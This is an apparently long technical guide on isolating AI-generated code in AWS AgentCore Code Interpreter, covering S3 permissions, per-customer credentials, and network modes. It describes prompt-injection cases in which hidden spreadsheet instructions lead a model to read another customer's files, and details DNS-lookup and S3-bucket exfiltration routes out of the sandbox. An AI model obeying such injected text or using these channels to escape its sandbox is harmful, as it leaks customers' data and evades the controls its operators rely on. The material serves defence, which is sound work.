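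Object Lock is a stronger protection that keeps anyone from deleting a specific version of an object before a set date. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. In compliance mode, not even the account's root user can override it, and the only way to delete the version early is to delete the whole AWS account.

According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, the lock doesn't prevent new versions or delete markers from being added on top of the protected version. Locking the script would therefore preserve the original, but the next session could still fetch the altered copy.

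| Protection for the script | What happens when hostile code tries to replace it | What the next session fetches |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | The original is lost | The altered script |
| Versioning | S3 keeps the original as an earlier version | The altered script |
| Versioning and Object Lock | S3 keeps the original and nobody can remove it early | The altered script |
| A create-only rule that covers its name | S3 refuses the upload | The original |
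| No write permission for its name | S3 refuses the upload | The original |

Removing the write permission is the simplest of the five and costs nothing extra. Versioning is still useful on the output folder, where the code must be able to write and so can damage earlier results. Compliance mode suits records that a company must keep by law, but it is risky for a bucket that generated code can fill. If the bucket locks every new object by default, a faulty loop could produce thousands of files that the company must pay to keep until the lock expires. The role shouldn't have permission to set lock periods, because the code could then choose a very long one. An AWS bucket policy can also set a maximum period.

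### Encryption keys as a second lock

A customer can have S3 encrypt objects with a key held in AWS's Key Management Service. Reading such an object requires permission to decrypt with that key as well as permission to read the object. Writing one requires permission to generate data keys. S3 bucket policies can't grant either key permission.

Encryption keys are also an exception to the rule that either policy is enough. A key's own policy must allow access, so a line in the role's policy is never sufficient. This gives sensitive files some protection against careless storage policies. If the payroll bucket is encrypted with a key that the interpreter's role can't use, the role can't read the files even if the bucket's policy grants it access by mistake. This protection is lost if the role may use every key in the account.

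For small files, a developer can also prevent the code from reading back the results it writes, by granting permission to generate data keys but not to decrypt. This fails for large files, because completing an upload in parts also requires permission to decrypt.

Encryption keys are less useful for restricting access to individual files within a bucket. A policy can limit a key's use to particular objects, but many customers turn on S3 Bucket Keys to reduce the number of paid requests to the key service. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* warns that policies limited to single objects stop working once the feature is on, because S3 then sends the key service the bucket's identifier instead of the object's. The log of key use also records only the bucket, which makes it harder to work out which files a compromised session decrypted. Anyone who wants separate keys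 for separate tasks is better off giving each task its own bucket.

If an upload refers to an encryption key by its alias, a short nickname, the key service looks up the alias in the requester's account. AWS warns that when the role and the bucket belong to different accounts, the data can end up encrypted with a key that the bucket's owner doesn't control. It recommends using the key's full identifier instead.

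### Checking who owns the bucket

S3 finds a bucket by name, and most bucket names come from a single set shared by all AWS customers. When a customer deletes a bucket, somebody else can claim its name. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* therefore advises customers not to rely on naming conventions for security.

This matters a lot for a job that downloads a script and runs it. Suppose a company deletes the bucket from AWS's example at the end of a project but leaves the job and its role in place. An outsider then creates a bucket with the same name and opens it to everyone. The role's policy still allows access to any bucket with that name, and the new bucket's policy allows the role, so the job would run the outsider's script with the role's credentials and upload its results to the outsider's bucket.

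The account condition in AWS's example prevents this, because the new bucket belongs to a different account. The condition is easy to leave out, and both Jinno's policy and the one AWS calls "properly scoped" on its credentials page lack it. It also stops the code from using buckets in other accounts, such as one that holds a supplier's files or a public dataset. A developer who needs such a bucket can add a separate read-only grant limited to that bucket and its owner's account.

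A program can also check who owns a bucket by including the expected owner's account number in each request. AWS's *Verifying bucket ownership with bucket owner condition* gives the example of Bea, a developer who builds an application against a bucket in her test account and forgets to change the bucket name before launch. The application runs without errors but writes production data into the test account. If Bea had included the production account's number, S3 would have refused the requests and she would have noticed the mistake at once. The check confirms only the owner, so it wouldn't catch a wrong bucket in the right account.

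For code that a model writes, the condition in the role's policy is much better than the check in the request. The policy applies to every request made under the role, whereas a model may forget to include the account number in a request, and hostile code will leave it out on purpose. The check in the request is useful for the developer's own tools, which often run with broad permissions.

AWS's Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit, which deploys agents, packages them through CodeBuild, AWS's service for building software, under a role separate from the agent's, according to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*. AWS's *CVE-2026-4269*, a bulletin of 16 March 2026, reports that versions of the toolkit before 0.1.13 did not verify who owned an S3 bucket. An outsider could therefore have inserted code during the build, and that code would then have run in AgentCore Runtime.

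The bulletin doesn't explain how an outsider would get hold of the bucket. NIST's *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Amazon's classification of the flaw as unverified ownership combined with predictable identifiers. This is consistent with an outsider guessing the bucket's name and claiming it first. Only customers who built with an affected version after 24 September 2025 were at risk. AWS fixed the flaw in version 0.1.13 and told customers to upgrade. Upgrading doesn't change agents that are already running, so anyone who used an affected version should probably rebuild their agents too.

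This flaw shows that narrowing the interpreter's role isn't enough if an outsider can change the agent itself. Code inserted during the build would run with the agent's execution role and wouldn't need to go through the code interpreter.

Raters disagree about how serious a missing ownership check is. *CVE-2026-4269* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the toolkit flaw at 7.5 out of 10 on the older severity scale and 5.8 on the newer one. *Missing S3 bucket owner condition*, a rule in AWS's own code scanner, is rated "Low" and gives Bea's kind of accident as its example. Both ratings fit the cases they describe. Writing data to the wrong bucket is usually an embarrassment, but fetching and running code from the wrong bucket can give an attacker control of an agent. AWS's storage example does both, so it belongs with the serious cases.

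In March 2026 AWS offered a way to avoid the problem for new buckets. AWS's *Introducing account regional namespaces for Amazon S3 general purpose buckets* describes names that end in the owner's account number, the region and a fixed marker, and S3 doesn't let other accounts use them. The feature costs nothing extra, and an organisation can require its employees to use it. Putting an account number into an ordinary bucket name, as Jinno did, doesn't give this protection. The feature is opt-in, and customers can't rename existing buckets to use it, so roles that use older buckets still need the account condition.

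## How can one code tool serve many users without mixing their data?

A policy limited to one folder keeps code out of the rest of the bucket, but it doesn't separate users whose files share that folder. That becomes a problem if the company behind the sales-report agent starts selling it to other businesses. Customer A's spreadsheets go into `customer-a/` and customer B's into `customer-b/`, both in a bucket named `agent-files`. If one code interpreter with one execution role handles every request, that role must be able to read both folders.

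An employee of A then uploads a spreadsheet with instructions hidden in a cell. The model follows them and writes Python that also opens the files in `customer-b/`. S3 allows the requests because the role has permission, and A receives a report containing B's sales figures. The same thing can happen without an attacker if the model gets a folder name wrong.

As with the three regional managers, a single role limited to the rights all its users share couldn't read any of the files. The code's permissions have to change with the customer, and there are four main ways to do this on AWS.

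### A role and an interpreter for each customer

The most direct way is to create a separate role for every customer. An interpreter's role is the same for all its sessions, so every customer also needs a separate interpreter. The permissions policy of A's role would include this statement, plus the condition on the bucket owner's account:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
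  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::agent-files/customer-a/*"
}
```

S3 enforces the limit on every request, and A's sandbox never contains credentials that give access to B's folder. The agent program only has to pick the right interpreter.

The drawback is the number of roles and interpreters to manage. AWS allows 1,000 roles per account by default and automatically approves increases up to a maximum of 10,000. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a default of 1,000 code interpreters per account in each region, which account holders can ask support to raise. A company with 3,000 customers therefore needs both increases. At the default rate of five creations a second, creating its interpreters takes ten minutes. Before it reaches 10,000 customers, the company runs out of roles and has to spread its customers over several accounts.

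### Session policies

A program that takes on a role can attach a session policy, and the session can then do only what both the role's policy and the session policy allow. One role can therefore cover the whole bucket, and the program narrows it for each request. For a request from A it would attach:

```json
{"Version":"2012-10-17","Statement":[{"Effect":"Allow",
"Action":["s3:GetObject","s3:PutObject"],
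"Resource":"arn:aws:s3:::agent-files/customer-a/*"}]}
```

That is about 150 characters. AWS's *assume_role* gives a combined limit of 2,048 characters for all the session policies in one request, which leaves room for more than forty folders with names this short. A policy that lists individual files with long names reaches the limit much sooner. AWS also compresses the policies and any tags into a packed form with its own size limit, so a request can fail even if its text is within the character limit.

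Sessions last an hour by default, and a program can request 15 minutes to 12 hours if the role's settings allow it. But an agent program usually runs under a role already, and AWS caps a session at one hour when one role takes on another. For agents, AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes in *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*.

The 3,000 customers now need only one role. AWS accepts 600 requests a second to its credential service from one account in one region, so issuing credentials for every customer takes at least five seconds. Starting 3,000 interpreter sessions takes 100 seconds at the default rate of 30 a second, so the credentials aren't the bottleneck.

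Session policies separate users' data only if the program attaches one to every session. A session without one has the role's full access to all 3,000 folders. The reports still come out correctly, so nobody is likely to notice the omission until code opens the wrong folder.

A session policy can also be too loose. The sample code in AWS's security guidance for agents attaches a ready-made read-only policy. This stops the session from changing anything, but the session can still read every file the role can read, so the policy would not separate A from B.

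### Session tags

A session tag is a label, such as `customer` = `customer-a`, that a program attaches when it takes on a role. The role's permissions policy can contain a placeholder, which AWS replaces with the label when it evaluates a request:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::agent-files/${aws:PrincipalTag/customer}/*"
}
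```

Without the slash after the placeholder, a session with the label `customer-1` could also open `customer-10/`.

The role's trust policy must allow tagging, and it can refuse any session that has no label:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/report-agent"},
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:TagSession"],
  "Condition": {"StringLike": {"aws:RequestTag/customer": "?*"}}
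}
```

The pattern `?*` requires the label to have at least one character, because AWS would otherwise accept an empty one. If the program omits the tag, AWS rejects the request and the job fails visibly, so tags seem a better foundation than session policies. A program can still add a session policy to narrow access further, such as to a single spreadsheet.

This trust policy lists only the agent's role. If it trusted the whole account, and the storage role had permission to take on roles, code with A's credentials could request a new session with B's label.

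According to AWS, a session can have up to 50 tags, with values of up to 256 characters, and each tag holds a single value. An accountant who works for both A and B would therefore need two sessions. The tags also appear in AWS's activity logs, which helps an investigator identify whose session opened a file.

Tags also make the first arrangement easier to maintain. A tag can belong permanently to a role, so a company with 3,000 roles can tag each one and attach the same policy to all of them. Changing the policy then takes one edit instead of 3,000.

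### Services that issue credentials for each user

S3 Access Grants keeps the list of who may read what outside the policies. An administrator records each permission as a grant, which links an identity to a location and an access level. The grant for A's analysts would contain:

```text
Identity:      the directory group for A's analysts
Location:      s3://agent-files/customer-a/*
Access level:  READWRITE
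```

According to AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts*, a program that uses the identity in the grant can then request temporary credentials for a specific path and access level. If the grant covers more than that path, the program can choose the "Minimal" option to limit the credentials to the path it requested. If no grant covers the request, the program gets no credentials. The credentials last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and S3 enforces their limits.

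In *Getting started with S3 Access Grants*, AWS recommends the service to users whose bucket policies are reaching the 20 KB limit. That limit leaves less than seven characters for each of 3,000 customers, so a bucket policy couldn't list their folders one by one. AWS allows 100,000 grants per region in each account, according to *S3 Access Grants limitations*. The 3,000 customers would need one grant each, or two if their input and output folders have different access levels.

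The difficulty is giving each user an identity that S3 can look up. AWS also recommends the service for staff who log in through a corporate directory such as Microsoft Entra ID or Okta, so it suits an agent that serves a company's own employees. Outside customers usually aren't in that directory. The company could create an AWS role for each customer, but that would bring back the 3,000 roles. If the agent program requests credentials under its own role, S3 looks up the agent's grants, which would have to cover every user.

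| Method | Needed for 3,000 customers | If the program doesn't specify a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Role and interpreter for each | 3,000 roles and 3,000 interpreters | It has no interpreter to start |
| Session policies | One role and one interpreter | The code can reach all 3,000 folders |
| Session tags | One role and one interpreter | AWS refuses the session |
| S3 Access Grants | 3,000 to 6,000 grants, and an identity for each customer | It gets no credentials |

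### Can AgentCore pass a user's identity into the sandbox?

Session policies, session tags and S3 Access Grants all require someone to request credentials for a particular customer. With an attached role, AgentCore requests the credentials itself, and a developer cannot tell it which customer a session is for.

According to AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession*, the request that starts a session has fields only for the interpreter, a session name, a time limit, security certificates, a token that prevents duplicates and two tracing identifiers. It has no field for a user, role, session policy or tags. The request that runs code includes the session's identifier, the code and any files, but no user. A developer could name the session `customer-a`, but the name doesn't affect what the code may read.

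Other parts of AgentCore can do this. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* describes how Runtime checks a user's login token and can pass the user's details to other services. A database can then return only the records of that user's department. In October 2026 AWS added "session context keys" to the newer version of Runtime, so that each session sharing one execution role can be limited to its own data. AWS's release notes up to November list nothing similar for Code Interpreter.

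A company could therefore run the generated code on the agent's own machine in Runtime to get the newer feature. This would be a bad choice for most agents, because the code could then use the agent's role.

### Giving each session its own narrowed credentials

The usual workaround is to create the interpreter without a role and have the agent program supply credentials. For each request, the program checks who the customer is and assumes a storage role with that customer's tag. It then starts a new interpreter session and puts the resulting credentials there for the code to use. These credentials are separate from the agent's own, which the code should never get.

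The program should add the credentials itself, after the model has written the code. If they appear in the prompt, the model may repeat them in an answer, and they may end up in the application's logs.

Hostile code in A's session can't reach B's folder, but it can still read every file in `customer-a/` and overwrite earlier reports. A session policy that allows access only to the uploaded spreadsheet and a new output folder reduces the damage.

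The code can also copy the credentials and, as with an attached role, use them outside the sandbox. Stopping the interpreter session doesn't cancel them. Since 15 minutes is the shortest duration AWS offers, a job that finishes in two minutes leaves credentials that work for another thirteen minutes. If the company discovers a theft in that time, it can update the role to deny requests from sessions with A's tag, without interrupting other customers.

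Credentials can also expire before a long job finishes. An interpreter session can run for eight hours, but credentials that one role obtained from another expire after one hour, so the program has to supply new ones at least seven times. A developer may be tempted to avoid this by attaching a role that can access every customer's files, which would undo the separation between customers.

This arrangement takes more work than attaching a role, and the developer's own program has to handle secrets. The developer can avoid credentials for small files by sending them with the request, and may be able to avoid them for larger files by using a signed link or a trusted intermediary.

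### One machine per session

Each session runs in its own virtual machine, which keeps its files separate from other sessions' files. Credentials don't provide this separation once files are inside the sandbox. According to AWS's *Session management*, AgentCore also clears the machine's memory when the session ends.

This protection works between sessions, so it doesn't separate customers who share one. If the program reuses A's session for B, A's spreadsheet is still there, along with any packages or background programs A's code left behind. Each customer should get a new session, even if they have to wait for it to start.

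AWS allows only 1,000 interpreter sessions at a time by default, which may tempt developers to reuse a session for several customers. If 3,000 customers request a report at nine o'clock and the program lets every session run to the default 15-minute limit, the last thousand reports start half an hour late. If the program instead stops each session when its two-minute job finishes, they start after about four minutes. AWS can also raise the 1,000-session quota.

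AWS says that it cleans up a session's data when the session ends, but it also gives a 30-day retention period for session data and doesn't explain how the two relate. A company that has promised its customers immediate deletion should ask AWS what the 30 days cover.

The program must also track which session belongs to which user. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that Runtime doesn't check whether a session identifier belongs to the caller. If a company's server calls Runtime on behalf of all its users and accepts the identifier from the user's browser, one user can send a request into another's session. AWS recommends that the server look up the identifier from the user's login instead. Code Interpreter requests also include a session identifier but don't identify the user, so the same precaution makes sense there.

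For sensitive cases, AWS recommends that each user or customer call the agent under a separate AWS identity. This works only if each identity is restricted to its own customer's agent, because AWS checks whether a caller may call the agent but not whether it may use a particular session.

The Instances option in Runtime, which AWS added in August 2026, runs agents on larger virtual machines in the AWS customer's own account. Several agents can run on one machine, where they share files and any code can read the credentials of every agent's role. Agents that serve different customers should therefore run in different sessions, since each session has its own machine.

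### Shared folders

Files kept after the session ends can mix customers' data again. If the code for every customer saves its results in a common `reports/` folder, any session that can read that folder can read customer A's report. Each customer's results should go into that customer's own folder, under the same tag as the input.

Some sharing is useful, though, because all customers may need the same report template or exchange-rate table. The simplest solution is a separate folder that every session can read but none can change.

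AWS has made this kind of sharing easier for agents in Runtime. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026) announces that a company can attach a file system to every session. AWS suggests using it for tool libraries and project files that several sessions or agents need. Changes can also synchronise with an S3 bucket, so one bad write can affect sessions on many machines.

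In November 2026 AWS added a way to attach an S3 bucket that gives each session its own folder. If the folder name is fixed, sessions share the files instead, so one setting determines whether storage is private or shared. Private folders belong to a session rather than to a customer. If customer A returns the next day and gets a new session, the agent won't find yesterday's files in the new folder unless the program copies them.

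### Who chooses the customer's label

All of these methods depend on the agent program identifying the customer correctly. A developer might give the model a tool that opens a customer's files and let the model fill in the customer's name. The instructions hidden in A's spreadsheet can then direct the model to enter `customer-b`. The program requests a session with that label, AWS issues valid credentials for B's folder, and the policies allow the access as designed.

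The program should therefore take the label from the customer's verified login, and the model should have no way to set it. Labels in a web form or request text are also unsafe, because the customer can edit them.

AgentCore contains an example of this risk. One of its operations accepts any user identifier the caller supplies and issues a token that lets an agent act for that user. AWS recommends that production applications with login tokens deny this operation and use another that requires the login token. But its ready-made full-access policy allows the riskier operation, and so does its sample execution role for agents, which developers are likely to copy.

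A developer can also prevent the agent program from choosing which customer's data it uses. With AWS's web identity login, the company's login service writes the customer's label into a signed token. AWS checks the signature and turns the label into a session tag, so the program can't change A's label to B's. This also avoids the one-hour cap, because no role takes on another. The login service must be able to add the label, and the storage role must accept only sessions that come from that service. If the agent program can still take on the role directly, it can choose any customer.

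Even then, the program handles every logged-in user's tokens, so a bug could attach B's token to A's request. An intruder who controlled the program could use any token that passed through it. The code that exchanges tokens for credentials should therefore run where neither the model nor the generated code can change it.

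## What do network settings block, and what do they let through?

Even if customer A's code has credentials only for A's folder, it must open A's spreadsheet to write the report. Whether the code can then send the figures to a stranger depends mainly on the interpreter's network setting. The developer chooses this setting when creating the interpreter, and it applies to every session.

### What each mode allows

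AgentCore has three network modes. Public puts no limit on where code can connect, Sandbox blocks almost everything except S3, and VPC lets the customer choose what to allow. AWS added the VPC option for code interpreters on 25 September 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025).

In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) ran the same script in all three modes on 26 April 2026. The table combines those results with AWS's documentation and tests by BeyondTrust and Sonrai Security.

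| Can the code reach this? | Public | Sandbox | VPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer's own storage | Yes, if the role allows it | Yes, if the role allows it | Only if the customer adds a route to S3 |
| Storage in other accounts | Yes | Yes | Only if the customer's route to S3 allows it |
| Other AWS services | Yes | No | Only those the customer adds a route to |
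| Name lookup (DNS) | Any name | AWS names only, since April 2026 | Any name, unless the customer filters lookups |
| The internet | Yes | No | Only if the customer adds a route |

In Sandbox mode, Gebala's script could look up the names of four AWS services but connect only to S3. Its connections to AgentCore, Bedrock's models and the service that issues temporary credentials failed. BeyondTrust says Sandbox mode could also reach DynamoDB, an AWS database, but Gebala didn't try it, and AWS lists only S3.

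AWS gives mixed guidance on which mode to choose. The console instructions in *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* offer Sandbox and Public but not VPC, and all three code samples on the page select Public. However, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, a rule customers can use to check their settings automatically, marks an interpreter as non-compliant if it uses Public or Sandbox mode.

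### How name lookups carried data out

A DNS lookup can carry data out because it goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner. An outsider who owns a domain can therefore see the names looked up under it. If hostile code puts a piece of a file into the name, the outsider receives that piece and can send instructions back in the answer. Blocking web traffic doesn't prevent this, because the code never has to connect to the outsider's server.

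BeyondTrust reported to AWS on 1 September 2025 that Sandbox mode let such lookups through. AWS reproduced the problem within three days but asked for proof that an outsider could use it to control the sandbox interactively, which the researchers supplied on 20 October. AWS deployed its first fix on 1 November, told the researchers on 17 November that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors", and announced the documentation change on 23 December. It rated the severity 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

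Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported the same leak on 17 November, the day AWS told BeyondTrust about the rollback. Its researchers had found a link in the metadata service for uploading logs to a bucket that AWS owns. They reasoned that a machine must be able to look up S3's address to upload there, and then found that it could look up any other address too. When they put a dummy secret in a name and looked it up, the secret reached their own server. The upload link was less serious because it allowed writing to only one location, and AWS said it was there by design.

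In both cases, an outsider had to get hostile code into the interpreter, for example through prompt injection, and the session had to contain something worth stealing. Unit 42 argues that the name "sandbox" made the second condition more likely to be met, because customers who trust it often attach powerful roles they would never give a Public interpreter. Unit 42 gives no figures, but the argument is plausible because AWS had promised complete isolation.

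AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", that Sandbox mode needed name lookups for S3 to work, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. Code does need to look up S3's address to reach it, but it doesn't need to look up other people's domains, as AWS's later fix showed.

BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April. Eleven days later, Gebala's lookups of Google and GitHub from Sandbox mode failed. Sonrai Security also found that outside names no longer resolved, while S3's still did. Gebala wondered whether Unit 42 had actually tested Public mode instead, because Sandbox mode no longer behaved as Unit 42's report described. A simpler explanation is that Unit 42 published its report on 7 April, before the fix.

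AWS didn't mention the change in its April release notes. After the reports, it replaced the documentation's promise of complete isolation with a statement that Sandbox mode could reach S3 and look up domain names. AWS now says only that the mode has "limited external network access to AWS services" and can reach S3.

### Storage as a way out

The remaining exception, S3 access, lets through much more than the DNS exception AWS closed. Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, published in the month after the DNS fix, reports that code in Sandbox mode could read and write buckets belonging to other accounts and organisations. An outsider can therefore leave instructions in a bucket for the code to fetch, then collect the results from the same bucket. Sonrai's researcher demonstrated this by extending BeyondTrust's test tool to control a sandboxed interpreter entirely through S3.

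BeyondTrust's DNS test sent data in pieces of at most 60 encoded characters, or 45 bytes. Sending a one-megabyte spreadsheet this way would have taken about 22,000 lookups, which a company monitoring its DNS traffic might have noticed. A single S3 upload can send the same spreadsheet and look like ordinary storage traffic.

The interpreter didn't need an execution role to reach the outsider's bucket. If the bucket was public, the code could read and write it with unsigned requests. The code could also use a private bucket if it had a presigned URL, a signed web link that permits one storage operation for a limited time.

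This weakens the protection a developer gets by attaching no role. Without a role, hostile code has no credentials to steal, but it can still copy the manager's spreadsheet, which the agent program sent with the request, to a stranger's bucket.

Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability. Access to S3 is a documented feature of Sandbox mode, AWS can't know which buckets each customer needs, and new restrictions could break jobs that work today. These reasons explain why AWS can't block other accounts for everyone, but not why it couldn't offer customers an optional list of permitted buckets, which wouldn't affect existing jobs.

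### Why limits on the role don't stop it

The account condition in a role's policy covers only requests signed with the role's credentials, because S3 checks the permissions of whoever signed the request. If the code uses a link that an outsider signed, S3 checks the outsider's permissions, and the outsider can write to their own bucket. If nobody signed the request, S3 checks only whether the bucket is open to the public.

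| Who signed the request | Does the role's policy apply? | Does a VPC endpoint's policy apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter's role | Yes | Yes |
| An outsider, who gave the code a link or keys | No | Yes |
| Nobody | No | Yes |

Gebala missed this, concluding that an attacker could send data through S3 only if the role had permission on the attacker's bucket, and that the defence was a narrower role, "not network controls". But Gebala hadn't tested the whole chain, and Sonrai's experiment shows that an interpreter with no permissions can send data out.

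Service control policies and resource control policies don't help either, because an outsider's link to an outsider's bucket involves none of the organisation's identities or resources. The organisation can block such a request only on the network that carries it, and AWS runs that network in Sandbox mode.

Sandbox mode probably still allows all this. AWS's documentation still describes S3 access without limiting whose buckets the code can reach, and its release notes up to November 2026 list no change. The notes are weak evidence because they also left out the DNS fix. A company that depends on the answer can check in a few minutes by having code in the sandbox try to read a harmless file in a public bucket the company owns in another account.

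Sandbox mode is still reasonable when the files aren't confidential, as in Jinno's analysis of public taxi data. For customers' sales figures, Sonrai's advice to use VPC mode and restrict the route to S3 seems right.

### Building a VPC that reaches only the company's storage

Suppose the company behind the sales-report agent wants its interpreter to reach its own S3 buckets and nothing else. It needs a custom interpreter in VPC mode, since customers can't change the settings of the ready-made one. The network has five parts:

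```text
Subnets          two private subnets, with no route to the internet
Security group   outbound HTTPS to S3 only; nothing inbound
S3 endpoint      a gateway endpoint, in the route tables of both subnets
Endpoint policy  only this organisation's identities and buckets
DNS Firewall     allow names under amazonaws.com; block all others
```

A subnet is a section of the VPC, and a private subnet has no direct route to the internet. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* recommends at least two subnets in different availability zones (separate groups of data centres), so that a failure in one zone doesn't stop the tool. AgentCore supports only certain zones in each region, and creating the interpreter fails if a subnet is in any other zone. The code has no internet access unless the customer adds a NAT gateway, which passes outgoing traffic from private subnets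 to the internet.

The security group is a firewall around the interpreter's network connection. A new group allows all outgoing traffic, so the company should replace that rule with one that allows only HTTPS to S3's addresses, which AWS keeps in a ready-made list. AWS shares network connections between agents that use the same subnets and security groups, so it makes sense to give the interpreter its own group.

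Gebala's first three attempts to run code in VPC mode timed out because the interpreter and the private connections to AgentCore were in the same security group, and the group blocked traffic between its own members. Adding a rule to allow that traffic solved the problem. An S3 gateway endpoint works through the route table and has no security group, so the design above probably doesn't need that rule.

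The gateway endpoint gives the subnets a free, private path to S3. Without one, Gebala's connection to S3 timed out even though the address lookup succeeded. A gateway endpoint covers only buckets in its own region, so a company that keeps its files in another region has to copy them or use another kind of connection.

By default, the endpoint lets through requests to any bucket in the region, including an outsider's. A company that moves from Sandbox to VPC mode and keeps the default has therefore left the storage channel open. This policy closes it:

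```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-a1b2c3d4e5",
      "aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-a1b2c3d4e5"
    }}
  }]
}
```

The `Principal` line allows any caller and the `Resource` line any bucket, but a request must also meet both conditions. `aws:PrincipalOrgID` requires the signer to belong to the company's organisation, so it stops unsigned requests and links that an outsider signed. `aws:ResourceOrgID` requires the bucket to belong to the organisation, so it stops the role's own credentials from writing to an outsider's bucket. The endpoint never grants access by itself, so the role still needs its own permission for each file.

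The `Action` line allows reading and writing objects but not listing them, so a job that searches a folder also needs `s3:ListBucket`. A large organisation should also replace the `*` in the `Resource` line with the names of the buckets the agent uses. Otherwise hostile code could leave data in any colleague's badly protected test bucket, if the role's policy also allowed it. AWS's sample endpoint policies for hosted agents name individual buckets.

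The policy also blocks public datasets and suppliers' buckets. The company can add a statement that allows reading from one named bucket. Even read-only access carries some risk if an outsider controls the bucket, because hostile code can put data in the names of the files it requests, and the outsider can log those names. It is safest to have a trusted program copy outside data into the company's own storage.

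### Filtering name lookups

The network described so far has no route to the internet, but it still has the DNS leak that AWS closed in Sandbox mode. Gebala's VPC interpreter had no internet connection and could still look up google.com. Every VPC has a name server, run by AWS, that forwards DNS queries to the internet for any machine in the network, and security groups don't filter traffic to that server. Gebala didn't set up an outside server to receive data, so the test doesn't demonstrate data theft, but it does show that the path BeyondTrust and Unit 42 used is open.

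So AWS's advice to use VPC mode for complete isolation is not enough on its own. Unit 42 and BeyondTrust both report that AWS also told customers about lookup controls, but a company could easily follow the VPC advice and skip those controls. Since 15 April, that company would be more exposed to leaks through lookups than if it had stayed in Sandbox mode.

Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service, checks lookups before they leave the VPC. Gebala used two rules:

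| Order | Names | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `amazonaws.com` and `*.amazonaws.com` | Allow |
| 2 | `*` (everything else) | Block, and answer that the name doesn't exist |

With these rules in place, the same code in the same VPC could no longer look up google.com but could still look up AWS names. Lookups under Amazon's domain go to Amazon's own name servers, so outsiders don't see them.

DNS Firewall costs $0.60 per million lookups. If the company produces 3,000 reports a day and each needs 20 lookups, it pays about a dollar a month for 1.8 million lookups. AWS also sells advanced rules that try to detect data hidden in lookups, at $0.16 an hour for each VPC, or about $115 a month. A company that already blocks every name outside AWS gets little from these rules.

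### What the VPC costs

| Part | Setup | Charge | What the code loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private subnets | Two, in zones that AgentCore supports | None | The internet, including package downloads |
| Security group | One outgoing rule | None | Connections to anything but S3 |
| S3 gateway endpoint | An entry in each route table | None | Buckets in other regions |
| Endpoint policy | One document, to update as needs change | None | Public datasets and suppliers' buckets |
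| DNS Firewall | Two lists and two rules | $0.60 per million lookups | Lookups outside AWS |

The main cost is labour. Gebala spent about six hours and eight cents testing all three modes, including troubleshooting. VPC interpreters are also slower to set up and remove. Gebala's took about 30 seconds to become ready, while the others were ready at once. Its network connections stayed in the VPC for more than fifteen minutes after it was deleted, and AWS says they can remain for up to eight hours, so a script that deletes the VPC immediately after the interpreter will fail. AWS also warns that sessions may start more slowly with a VPC.

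For many jobs, the loss of package downloads matters most. It doesn't affect a company moving from Sandbox mode, where code can't download from outside sites either. But an agent that worked in Public mode may have been installing whatever packages it needed without anyone noticing. The sales report would probably still run, since pandas and numpy come with the interpreter, but a job with an unusual file format might fail.

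The cheapest remedy is to keep approved packages in one of the company's buckets and have the code install them from there. Someone has to add new packages and update old ones, and the agent can't solve a problem that requires a package nobody thought to add.

The alternative is to add a NAT gateway, which AWS bills by the hour and by the gigabyte, and restrict where its traffic can go. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026) describes how to use AWS Network Firewall to limit AgentCore tools to a list of approved domains. The company could approve the two sites that serve Python packages but not the site that accepts uploads.

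A domain list is weaker than having no route at all. The firewall reads the site's name from the start of each encrypted connection, and hostile code can give a false name. AWS calls this filtering "the first layer of a defense-in-depth approach". Approving a site where anyone can publish, such as GitHub, also recreates the storage problem, because an outsider can open an account there to receive the data. AWS advises listing the specific addresses an agent needs instead of broad categories. The DNS rules also need to allow the approved sites, and the security group has to permit HTTPS beyond S3. Without the domain list, code could then send its lookups over HTTPS to another name server and bypass DNS Firewall.

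A company that builds such a network also has to make sure its developers use it. AWS's *Use IAM condition keys with AgentCore Runtime and built-in tools VPC settings* explains that, since January 2026, administrators have been able to block the creation of any interpreter outside a VPC and specify the permitted subnets and security groups. This is better than the automatic check, which reports a bad setting only after somebody has chosen it. Both may miss the ready-made interpreter, because nobody in the company creates it and, as Gebala found, it doesn't appear in the list of interpreters that AWS gives to auditing programs. A company can block its use by denying its agents' roles permission to start sessions on it.

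### Making stolen credentials useless elsewhere

The endpoint policy controls where requests from the VPC can go. It has no effect on someone who has copied the role's credentials and uses them from a laptop at home. A statement in the role's permissions policy covers that case:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringNotEquals": {
    "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"
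  }}
}
```

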